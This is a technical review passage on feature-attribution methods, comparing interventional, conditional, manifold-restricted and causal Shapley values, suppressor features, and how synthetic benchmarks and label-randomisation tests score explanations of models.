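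Adding the copy cuts $B$'s credit by more than half. $B$ and $C$ together get only ⅓, less than $B$ had alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that if $B$ is sensitive and $C$ is an innocent-looking column that matches it, two fairness audits of the same function would produce different numbers, depending on whether they include $C$. The effect is milder in the mortality model, where the other features' conditional values became relatively smaller when Chen and colleagues added body mass index. Benchmark designers can therefore change a feature's credit by choosing which columns to include.

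### Inputs that could never occur

The main objection to interventional values is that computing them means filling in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, so the model is run on combinations that may be impossible. Rozenfeld gives the example of someone younger than 16 with a driving licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two, and almost every interventional calculation on it breaks that rule. In physics, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that independently mixing the variables of *Lorenz-63*, a three-variable model of convection, will typically produce states that the system never visits.

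Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem. A neural network's output on an input unlike its training data may be almost arbitrary, yet it counts as much in the average as any other output. Taufiq and colleagues modified the model in their simulation by adding five times the ignored feature to its output only outside a region that holds about 99.9% of the data. The test error stayed at zero, but for more than half of the points the interventional version now ranked the ignored feature above the one that determined every prediction inside the region.

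A dishonest owner could do this on purpose. Slack and colleagues, whose attack both Kumar and Taufiq describe, built classifiers that decide by race alone on real records but use irrelevant columns on artificial-looking ones. Attribution methods that fill in features independently give the classifier mostly artificial-looking records, so race appears unimportant. This is a more serious failure than the zero for sex in the census model, because here race does determine the decision for every real person.

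Frye and colleagues also tried to measure how often interventional explanations are wrong. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden value that is 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five features follow the opposite value. An isolation forest, which flags points that random splits separate quickly, detected the outliers with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features got the five largest scores. By that standard, interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

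Their answer key comes from how they made the outliers, so the test assumes that the forest relies on each of those five readings at least as much as on any other. The forest's accuracy can't establish that, and an interventional score that ranks the seventh feature above the second may correctly describe how the forest responds to altered inputs. Their evidence about the cause of the problem is better because it doesn't depend on the key. They plotted the forest's outputs during the calculation and found that it was often evaluating outliers that the calculation had created. Combining a normal record whose hidden value is 1 with one whose hidden value is 0 gives a mixed record, which is what an outlier looks like in this dataset.

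Rozenfeld replies that these are practical problems, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and that users can often fix them at least partly. This is a good answer for a linear model, whose formula is the same everywhere. It is less reassuring for a deep network, because nobody has a reason to trust its extrapolated outputs and the owner may have tampered with them.

### What conditioning costs

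Conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but computing them requires knowing how every group of features predicts the rest. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ groups, which is over a million for 20 features. In practice this requires a second model, of the features themselves, and any error in it carries over into the explanation. Frye and colleagues trained neural networks for this purpose. Taufiq and colleagues object that such a network can be harder to train than the model it is supposed to help explain.

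Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give four ways to do the estimation. The first treats the features as jointly normal. The second keeps each feature's observed distribution and uses a normal model only for the dependence between features. The third gives more weight to training records that resemble the case on its known features. The fourth uses those weighted records when few features are known, and one of the normal models otherwise.

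Aas and colleagues tested these against Kernel SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values that fills in features independently. In a test with ten skewed, correlated features, Kernel SHAP's average error was 1.182 and the best combined method's was 0.199. In a simpler test with three normal features, Kernel SHAP fell behind once the correlations exceeded 0.05.

These are errors from the "true" Shapley value, which Aas and colleagues define as the conditional one. The definition decides what happens to unused features. One of their tests has ten normal features and a label that is the sum of the first nine plus a little noise. Suppose that the fitted regression recovers this rule, every pair of features has correlation 0.5, and every feature equals 1. Once $s$ features are known, the expected value of each unknown one is $s/(s+1)$. Averaging over all orders, the true value for the tenth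 feature comes out as

$$\phi_{10}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s=1}^{9}\frac{s}{s+1}\approx0.71$$

The nine features that the model uses get about 0.92 each. A method that gave the tenth feature zero would score as less accurate in this test, even though the regression ignores that feature. In their own experiment, Janzing and colleagues instead took the regression coefficients as the truth. Each side's simulations show that its estimates come close to the quantity it prefers.

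The choice can change the explanation a customer receives. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of people's bank accounts. For one customer, the conditional method found that one group of features raised the predicted risk more than any other group, while Kernel SHAP found that the same group lowered it the most. They believe the conditional result but acknowledge that nobody knows the true values for real data.

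Part of the confusion dates from Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper, which defined SHAP values using conditional expectations but approximated them by filling in features independently to make the calculation feasible. Aas and colleagues treat this approximation as an error to correct. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they ask others not to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

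Software has since moved towards Janzing's position. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use interventional values by default. It also notes that *shapr* and *xplainfi*, which estimate conditional values, don't supply confidence intervals with established guarantees. A benchmark that reports a score for "SHAP" without giving the version and settings may therefore be scoring either interventional or conditional values.

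### Keeping only realistic inputs

Some researchers have looked for a version in between. Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which starts from the interventional calculation but discards inputs outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$ where real data are common:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in\mathcal{Z}\right]$$

The model's behavior outside $\mathcal{Z}$ does not affect the result, so an attack like Slack's fails as long as the region is accurate.

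This protection gives the ignored feature some credit. In the example with $f=x_2$, $\rho=0.9$ and the input $(1,1)$, let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the ellipse that holds the most likely 99.9% of the data. With $x_1$ fixed at 1, only values of $x_2$ between about −0.66 and 2.46 stay inside it. Their average is 0.41, so the ignored feature $x_1$ gets half of that, or 0.20. With an ellipse that holds 95% of the data, $x_1$ gets 0.33. Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and "causal accuracy", which the user sets by choosing $\mathcal{Z}$.

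In the example with two identical columns, inputs are realistic only when the columns match. Fixing $x_2$ therefore forces $x_1$ to the same value, and ManifoldShap returns the conditional answer, $x_1/2-\tfrac14$. So the compromise helps least with redundant features, which cause so much trouble in benchmarks.

It did better in the simulation, where the features were correlated but not identical. The table shows the percentage of points where each version ranked the ignored feature first, before and after the change to the model outside the data.

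| Version | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

Taufiq and colleagues repeated Slack's attack using the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants, with irrelevant columns they had made to correlate with race. Interventional and conditional Shapley values both ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first.

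Another proposal, by Yeh and colleagues, multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that rare inputs have little influence. Taufiq and colleagues show that the resulting attributions can explain the wrong function. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal features and the model is $e^{x_1^2/2}$, multiplying by the density cancels the part that depends on $x_1$, so the only feature the model uses gets zero credit.

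### When the features affect each other

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) instead ask what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world and the other features responded. Their test case is almost the same as the one above. The model outputs $\beta x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, and $x_2$ averages $\alpha x_1$ when $x_1$ is known. They compare four causal explanations of the same correlation. The last three columns show the credit given to $x_1$.

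| Causal structure | Their example | Interventional | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ affects $x_2$ | Season affects temperature; predict bike rentals | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| $x_2$ affects $x_1$ | Season affects temperature; predict hotel occupancy | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| A third factor affects both | Genes affect obesity and sleep apnoea; predict hours of sleep | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
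| Each affects the other | Obesity and sleep apnoea worsen each other; predict hours of sleep | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |

The interventional and conditional columns never change, because neither calculation uses the causal structure. Heskes and colleagues object to both methods. They compare an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C. The interventional version gives the same explanation for the predicted bike rentals on both days, although 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. The conditional version distinguishes the days, but in the heart-attack example it credits obesity even when a third factor explains the correlation.

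Their method needs causal knowledge that is often missing. The designers of a synthetic benchmark know which feature affects which because they wrote the data-generating process. They could therefore compute all three columns, but they would still have to decide which one to use.

### Four questions and one input

The table applies each version to the running example, $f=x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with $\rho=0.9$.

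| Version | Question it answers | Credit to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | How does the output change if someone types this value into its column and leaves the others alone? | 0 |
| ManifoldShap | The same, counting only inputs that resemble real data | 0.20, with the 99.9% region |
| Conditional | How does the best guess of the output change when someone learns this value? | 0.45 |
| Causal | How does the output change if someone changes the feature in the world? | 0.45 if $x_1$ affects $x_2$, 0 if a third factor explains the correlation |

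Experiments can show whether a model's output moves when only $x_1$ changes, how far an estimate is from the quantity it is meant to estimate, how a model behaves on strange inputs, and which version of an attribution method people find easier to read. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated as clearest a version that fills in every unknown feature separately, which makes the problem of unrealistic inputs worse.

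Two researchers who know the formula $f=x_2$ and the exact distribution of both features could still disagree about whether $x_1$ deserves a credit of 0 or 0.45. Further measurement would not settle this, because their dispute is about what "importance" should mean. Sarpong and Commey write that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is "usually ill-posed", since it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

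Like the loan and gene tests, another experiment by Frye and colleagues favours one version by design, here conditional values. They predicted whether people had taken LSD from which of ten other drugs they had taken. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten drugs and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The results agreed with the conditional values of one model trained on all ten. They should agree, because for a perfect model the conditional value function is the probability of the label given the known features, which is also what the retrained models estimate. The experiment confirms that conditional values can show which drugs predict LSD use, but not that the original model relied on those drugs.

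Benchmark designers can at least score each method against the quantity it estimates. For the model $f=x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the target is $(0,1)$ for an interventional method and $(0.45,\,0.55)$ for a conditional one. The usual answer key marks only the planted $x_1$, which gives $(1,0)$, and none of the four versions would return that for this model.

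## Does a feature used only to cancel noise count as important?

A model can also use a feature that by itself contains no information about the label, as it does with age in the blood pressure example. Haufe and colleagues use two small examples, A and B, to argue against highlighting such features.

### Changing the column and changing the person

In Example B, the label $Y$ and a feature $X_2$ are independent, and the other feature is $X_1=Y-X_2$. The best model adds the two features and recovers the label exactly:

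$$f=x_1+x_2=(Y-X_2)+X_2=Y$$

Suppose that $Y$ is a person's monthly income, $X_2$ is their spending and $X_1$ is the change in their bank balance. Suppose also, unrealistically, that spending is unrelated to income. Spending alone would then not help predict income, but a model given the change in the balance also needs spending to work out the income.

Now raise spending by 100 in two different ways.

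| Change | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer edits the spending column | unchanged | +100 | +100 |
| The person spends 100 more | −100 | +100 | unchanged |

Haufe and colleagues mean the second kind of change, in the world, when they write that the model is invariant to $X_2$. Janzing and colleagues mean the first kind, in the data table, when they define an input's effect, and by their definition the model is as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$. Both statements are correct because the two papers use "intervention" for different events.

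The choice affects what an attribution should look like. Suppose every quantity is measured as a difference from its average, and income and spending are normal with variance 1. If someone's income and spending are both 1 above average, their balance changed by exactly the average amount, so the input is $(0,1)$ and the output is 1. Interventional Shapley values give all the credit to spending, while conditional values give each feature one half. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, which account for the effects of changing a feature in the world, also give each feature one half. This is because half of the orders fix the balance before spending, and setting spending then changes the output.

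Crediting spending reasonably explains this prediction, because spending is the only unusual entry in the person's record. But it is misleading if the reader concludes that big spenders tend to earn more.

An auditor can make a related mistake. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, solely to remove that attribute's influence from the other features. If $X_2$ is such an attribute in Example B, the model's output is independent of it. If an auditor sees $X_2$ highlighted and has the column deleted, the company is left with $f=x_1=Y-X_2$, whose output depends on the attribute. The highlight correctly shows that the model uses the column, but the auditor also needs to know how.

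### Example A and what each method returns

The model in Example A can't remove all the noise. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$X_1=Y+H_1,\qquad X_2=H_2$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normal noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The second feature is pure noise, but it reveals something about the noise in the first. The best classifier takes the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with

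$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ only fixes the overall scale. For $s_1^2=0.8$, $s_2^2=0.5$ and $c=0.8$, values that Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues use in an illustration, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in absolute value, and using the suppressor along with $x_1$ raises the accuracy a classifier can reach from 87% to 97%.

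The model is linear and $X_2$ averages zero, so the suppressor's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its value:

$$\phi_2^{\text{int}}=w_2x_2$$

Under the conditional version, $x_2$ alone changes nothing, because the value of $x_1$ that it predicts cancels its own contribution exactly. Adding it after $x_1$ replaces the expected value of $X_2$ with the actual one. Averaging the two orders gives

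$$\phi_2^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12\,w_2\bigl(x_2-\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid x_1]\bigr)$$

This is zero only when $x_2$ equals its expected value given $x_1$. Conditional values, which Chen and colleagues call true to the data, therefore also credit a feature that is independent of the label.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived the results of many other methods for this example. The table shows some of these results, calculated with the numbers above. If a result depends on the input, the table gives its value at $(1,1)$.

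| Method | What it computes for $x_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the weight $w_2$ | −0.71 |
| Interventional Shapley | $w_2x_2$ | −0.71 |
| Conditional Shapley | half of $w_2$ times the surprise in $x_2$ | −0.32 |
| Permutation importance | added squared error when $x_2$ is shuffled, $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$ | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | added squared error when $w_2$ is set to zero, $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$ | 0.25 |
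| Pattern | covariance of $x_2$ with the output | 0 |
| FIRM | variability of the average output given $x_2$ | 0 |

LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, gives attributions proportional to the gradient here. A counterfactual explanation, which looks for the smallest change that would flip the decision, also changes the suppressor. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude the suppressor either, because $|w_2|$ can be more than twice $w_1$ when $X_1$ is much noisier than $X_2$.

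### Do ablation tests reward the wrong thing?

The table lists pixel flipping and permutation importance as attribution methods, but researchers also use tests like them to check whether other methods are faithful. Haufe and colleagues object that a method can score well on such tests by highlighting a suppressor. In Example A, setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the classifier's accuracy from 97% to 87%, and shuffling it lowers accuracy to 81%. An attribution that gives $x_2$ a high score therefore passes the test, although $x_2$ is independent of the label.

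One could reply that the attribution should pass, because the model uses $x_2$ and performs worse without it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that a test that alters one feature at a time has the same weakness as interventional Shapley values, because both methods run the model on unrealistic inputs.

That is a fair complaint about the 81%, but it doesn't explain the whole loss. Suppose a researcher replaces each $x_2$ with a new draw from its distribution given $x_1$, which keeps every input realistic. The new value adds no information about the label to what $x_1$ provides, so no classifier can be right more than 87% of the time. A new model trained without $x_2$ has the same limit. The suppressor therefore does help to predict the label once $x_1$ is known.

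So the ablation result correctly measures how much the model's performance depends on $x_2$, but it is not evidence that $x_2$ is associated with the label. A benchmark that uses ablation and one that uses the association property can give opposite results for the same highlight, even when both measure correctly.

### Images with a planted distractor

The linear benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues is a version of Example A that uses 8 by 8 images. Two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners, depend on the label. A distractor pattern, which changes at random from image to image, covers the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner therefore contains no information about the label, but a classifier can use it to cancel the distractor in the upper left.

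The designers scored the attributions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen blob pixel ranks above a randomly chosen other pixel. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but the scores of LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, little better than the 0.5 of a random ranking. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations did moderately well, and Pattern and FIRM scored close to 1. Permutation importance rated the upper right corner, which holds only the distractor, as much more important than the lower left, which holds only the signal. When the designers removed the lower left blob, so that the classifier had to rely more on the distractor, the methods did worse.

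Pattern's high score deserves some scrutiny. Pattern computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. If the model is nearly perfect, its output is nearly the label, and the covariance with the output is nearly the covariance with the label, which is how the designers made the answer key. Pattern's success depends on the model being good. In Example B, take a poorer model that predicts income from the change in the balance alone, $f=x_1$. The covariance of spending with this output is

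$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_2,\,Y-X_2)=-\operatorname{Var}(X_2)$$

Pattern now credits spending, which the model ignores and which is unrelated to income. That attribution is wrong under both definitions of ground truth.

### An exclusive-or label

Besides suppressors, the association property excludes some features that help determine the label, such as genes that matter only in an interaction. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and let the label $Y$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 otherwise. Whether $X_1$ is 0 or 1, $X_2$ is equally likely to match it or differ from it, so the label is 1 half the time. Each coin alone is therefore independent of the label, so neither can be credited under the property, although together they determine the label completely.

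A model that computes the exclusive-or of the two coins is perfectly accurate and uses both coins equally. At $(1,0)$, where the output is ½ above its average, both versions of the Shapley value give each coin ¼. Under the association property, both scores are false positives, and the only acceptable attribution is zero everywhere.

Loosening the property to admit such features would also admit suppressors, as the exclusive-or example shows. The same data distribution can come from a different process, in which $Y$ and $X_2$ are the independent coins and $X_1$ is their exclusive-or. This process is Example B with subtraction replaced by exclusive-or, and $X_2$ is a suppressor in it.

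| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ | Probability, coins determine the label | Probability, $X_2$ scrambles the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |

The best model is also the same in both processes. A method that has only the model and the data must therefore give $X_2$ the same score in both, even though changing $X_2$ in the world changes the label only in the first. No statistical test on these data can distinguish a noise-cancelling feature from one that helps determine the label, but benchmark designers can because they wrote the process.

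### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, respond by adding the causal structure to the calculation. In their running example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to check for diabetes ($Y=1$), which 15% of patients have. The patient has eaten breakfast with $C$ grams of carbohydrate, and

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25 and has no connection with diabetes.

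Consider a patient with a glucose reading of 140 who ate 100 grams. Applying Bayes' rule to the equation gives these probabilities of diabetes:

| What the doctor knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Breakfast only | 15% |
| Glucose only | 61% |
| Glucose and breakfast | 2% |

The large breakfast explains the high glucose reading. Ordinary Shapley values computed from these probabilities are +0.17 for glucose and −0.30 for breakfast. A careless reader could take the negative value to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

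Glucose is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Observing a collider links its causes even if they are otherwise unrelated, and this creates the negative score for breakfast. Martin and Haufe avoid the link by setting the other features instead of observing them. The credit for adding feature $X_j$ to a group $S$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)]$$

and the weights over groups are the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the patient's glucose to 140 by other means, the reading no longer says anything about diabetes or breakfast, so learning about breakfast changes nothing. Breakfast gets zero and glucose keeps its +0.17.

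The method also separates the two exclusive-or processes. When the coins determine the label, each coin gets ¼ at $(1,0)$. When $X_2$ scrambles the label, $X_1$ still gets ¼ and $X_2$ gets zero. In the first process, the method gives credit to features that the association property excludes. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero whenever the causal graph has no open path between it and the label. This is equivalent to the association property only if the graph is "faithful", meaning that it implies every independence in the data. The exclusive-or breaks that condition.

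The drawback, which Martin and Haufe acknowledge, is that the scores no longer add up to the prediction. In the breakfast example, the patient's risk is 13 points below average, but the scores total +0.17, so a doctor who saw only the scores would think the patient's data pointed towards diabetes.

They also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. For each system they estimated how strongly $X_1$ predicts the label alone, with $X_2$ observed, and with $X_2$ set. Where $X_2$ acted mostly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient of $X_1$ far from its value without $X_2$, while setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged. An algorithm recovered the causal graph from the data here, which is possible for linear systems with non-normal noise. On real measurements of eight proteins, where the task was to predict the level of the protein PKA, ordinary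 Shapley values gave the protein PKC a mixed or negative relevance. PKC's association with PKA is slightly positive, and the causal version preserved this. The correct attribution for those data is unknown, so this result shows only that the methods differ.

In most applications the causal graph has to come from experts, and the method assumes no hidden factor affects two of the variables. The scores also describe the label, not a trained model, so an engineer can't use them to learn what her model relies on.

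### Correcting explanations of images

A causal graph needs variables with a fixed meaning, which pixels don't have. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* proposes PatternLocal, a method for images that needs training data but no causal graph. PatternLocal works in three steps.

1. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around the input, for example with LIME.
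2. Collect training examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the input.
3. Score each feature by its covariance with the linear model's output across those examples, divided by the variance of that output.

The third step applies Pattern locally, using the linear model's output instead of the true labels. An explanation based on the true labels would describe the task rather than the network.

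The paper tests the idea on an exclusive-or problem with a suppressor. Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ be independent normal variables. The features are $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The best classifier uses $x_3$ to remove $d$ from the other two. LIME and gradients credit $x_3$, while the derivation shows that PatternLocal gives it zero and credits $x_1$ and $x_2$. But like $x_3$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of the label on their own. Under the association property, crediting them is therefore as wrong as crediting $x_3$, even though PatternLocal is correct to do so.

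The zero for $x_3$ also has a limitation, because its derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, while the method weights nearby examples more heavily, which changes the covariances. Suppose all three hidden variables have variance 1 and the input has $s_1=1$ and $s_2=-1$. The table rescales each result so that $x_1$ gets −1.

| Attribution | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear weights | −1 | 1 | 2 |
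| PatternLocal, all examples weighted equally | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| PatternLocal, normal weighting with standard deviation 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

As the weighting narrows further, the result approaches the original linear weights. The weighting has to be wide enough to capture how the noise is shared, but widening it makes the explanation less local.

The larger test used XAI-TRIS, with 40,000 images per dataset and networks that reached at least 90% accuracy. Half of the conditions used smoothed background noise, which neighbouring pixels share, so background pixels next to a tetromino can act as suppressors. One score measured how far the importance would have to move to land on the tetromino, and another measured the share that fell outside it. PatternLocal beat the other methods on the exclusive-or task, where both shapes appear and only the combination of their signs gives the class. It also did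 well on tetrominoes that move and rotate, except when the background was smoothed. In that case, it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than Sobel and Laplace filters, which detect edges without using the network.

These are best-case results because the experimenters tuned each method's settings to bring its output close to the known answer, which nobody can do on real images.

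### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Edge filters do well on XAI-TRIS because tetrominoes have sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution methods also respond mainly to what stands out in an image. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training sets with a translucent watermark in a fixed position:

- confounded: the watermark is on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats
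- balanced: it is on half of the images in each class
- none: no image has it

They trained networks on each set and confirmed that the confounded networks used the watermark. These networks had an AUROC of 0.92 on new confounded images but only 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks had an AUROC of 0.89 on both.

They then ran five attribution methods, among them Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, on the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever training set the network was trained on.

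| Comparison | Share of variation in the measure explained |
|---|---|
| Watermark present or absent in the test image | 45–67%, depending on the method |
| Trained on confounded or balanced images | 2–3% |

A Laplace filter gave the same pattern, with 39% explained by the watermark's presence. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods follow salience (how strongly something stands out) much more than what the network has learned.

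The evidence is strong that a highlighted watermark doesn't prove a shortcut, but less conclusive about whether the attributions were unfaithful. A balanced network may use the watermark as a suppressor, to correct the pixels underneath it, so a faithful attribution might highlight it for both networks. Even networks that had never seen a watermark did somewhat worse on watermarked images, with an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90 on the balanced set. The watermark must have affected their outputs, so a high attribution score on it isn't necessarily false.

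In a further test, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high values. They retrained the networks, which performed about as well as before. For the SHAP variant and one other method, the watermarked area now received less importance than the same area without a watermark. The images looked the same under both codes, so these methods appear to respond to the numbers that encode the colours. This may be partly because a baseline of zero means black under one code and white under the other.

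The balanced and watermark-free networks are the useful part of the design for benchmark designers. If a designer planted this watermark and tested only the confounded networks, all five methods and the edge filter would seem to have found the shortcut.

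## Can a benchmark establish what a model uses?

Clark and colleagues needed networks trained without the shortcut to see that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence of what a network uses. To score attributions against a network's behaviour, a benchmark designer has to find out what the network uses without relying on attribution. Researchers have tried three ways of doing this.

| Approach | Network that the designer tests | What the designer knows about it |
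|---|---|---|
| Randomise the labels, then plant a feature | One trained on the altered data | It can't be accurate without the planted feature |
| Set the weights by hand | One that nobody trained | Every step of its calculation |
| Remove parts of the input | Any trained network | How its output changes without each part |

### Randomising the labels

In the X-ray example, an accurate network may ignore the timestamp because the lesion predicts the diagnosis equally well. Zhou and colleagues remove this alternative by spoiling the labels. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, and only then plant a feature that matches the new labels. A network that uses nothing but the original image can be right, on average, at most

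$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

of the time. At $r=0.5$ the labels are coin flips, so nothing in the original image predicts them. A network whose expected accuracy is above $p^*$ must be using the planted feature.

A network that ignores the planted feature could still beat $p^*$ on a small test set by luck. With $N$ test images, its chance of reaching accuracy $p$ is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

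For 200 images and $p^*=0.5$, a network that ignored the planted feature would reach at least 95% accuracy with a probability of about $1.5\times10^{-44}$, the chance of getting at least 190 heads in 200 coin flips. The check is weaker when the labels keep more of their meaning. At $r=0.9$ the probability is about 0.8%, so roughly one in 120 such networks would pass.

The proof covers a region of the image. Suppose that positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images have one on the bottom edge. A network can recognise a negative image by the missing watermark on its top edge, so a correct attribution may highlight that edge even though the manipulation left it unchanged. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the union of the regions that any class's manipulation alters. They criticise earlier benchmarks for using only the region altered for the class in question, because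 this can lead to correct attributions being rejected.

The union has the same weakness as the wide mask in the X-ray example, because an attribution that highlights the bottom edge gets a full score even if the network uses only the top one. So label reassignment rules out the original features, but it doesn't show which of the planted pixels the network uses.

Zhou and colleagues tried the procedure on photographs of birds. They chose pairs of species that a network often confuses, randomised the labels completely, and altered the images of one class by blurring them, changing the brightness, shifting the hue, or adding noise or a watermark. They trained 100 networks, and 70 got more than 95% of the test images right. Those 70 networks had to be using the altered regions, so Zhou and colleagues expected nearly all of the attribution to fall there.

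None of the five methods Zhou and colleagues tested consistently met this expectation. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have put 40% there. The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and outputs "negative" by default when there is none. If so, a negative image contains nothing that a method such as LIME could hide to change the output.

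It's less clear that the planted feature should get 100% of the attribution. High accuracy shows that this feature decides the class, but attribution methods usually explain the network's numerical score. Let $w$ be $+1$ if an image has the watermark and $-1$ if not, and let $b$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on some detail of the plumage. A network that computes $69w+31b$ and reports the sign is always right, because the $b$ term can never outweigh the $w$ term. A faithful attribution of its score gives the plumage 31%. A network trained on random labels seems unlikely to use plumage this heavily, but the network could have memorised details of its training images, and test accuracy can't rule this out.

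To say how much credit a region should get, Zhou and colleagues had to adopt a definition. They used the Shapley value, with accuracy as the payoff. A guess is right half the time, the rest of the image alone gives an accuracy of at most $r$, and they take a near-perfect network to need only the planted region. The region's share of the credit is then at least

$$\frac{\tfrac12\left[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\right]}{1-0.5}=1.5-r$$

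or 70% at $r=0.8$. They trained 120 more networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1. SHAP's credit for watermarks clearly fell as $r$ rose, but its credit for the other manipulations did not. This is a little unfair to SHAP, which divides up individual predictions and not the network's accuracy.

The same method works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was more than 97% accurate. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the total attention weight, which determines how much each word counts when the network combines them. Here, too, the accuracy proves only that the network used the articles as a group. Any single article reveals the label, so a network may use one and ignore the rest.

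Zhou and colleagues recommend the procedure as a "dry run" before analysing the real model. The user trains a model that must use a known feature and checks that the chosen attribution method finds it. This is sensible, but the dry run tests a different network. A hospital's network, trained on real diagnoses, may combine lesions and timestamps in ways that a network trained on coin-flip labels never had to.

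### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues write their networks' weights themselves instead of training them, so they know how the networks work. Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours on a dark grey background and must identify the patch colour that covers the most pixels.

The network starts with detectors for single numbers, built from $\text{ReLU}(x)$, which returns $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. One detector returns 1 if a pixel's red value equals the target value and 0 for any other whole number. Others do the same for green and blue. The network adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU again. For the target colour (255, 127, 0), a matching pixel gives $1+1+1-2=1$, while (255, 127, 1) gives $1+1+0-2=0$. Later layers add up the matches for each colour, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities. One version has 17 layers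 and 675,033 parameters, comparable in size to a small trained network.

Zhang and colleagues also simulate a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar inputs. They add channels that switch on when a pixel's colour is neither a target nor the background, and random connections feed these channels into the counting layers. The output therefore becomes unpredictable if an attribution method fills part of the image with an unfamiliar colour.

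They measured how well each attribution matched the coloured pixels with an F1 score, and counted 0.5 as a pass.

- DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored the sign of the credit. It failed when they tested positive or negative credit separately.
- LIME, which scores segments of the image, passed or failed depending on the program that drew the segments.
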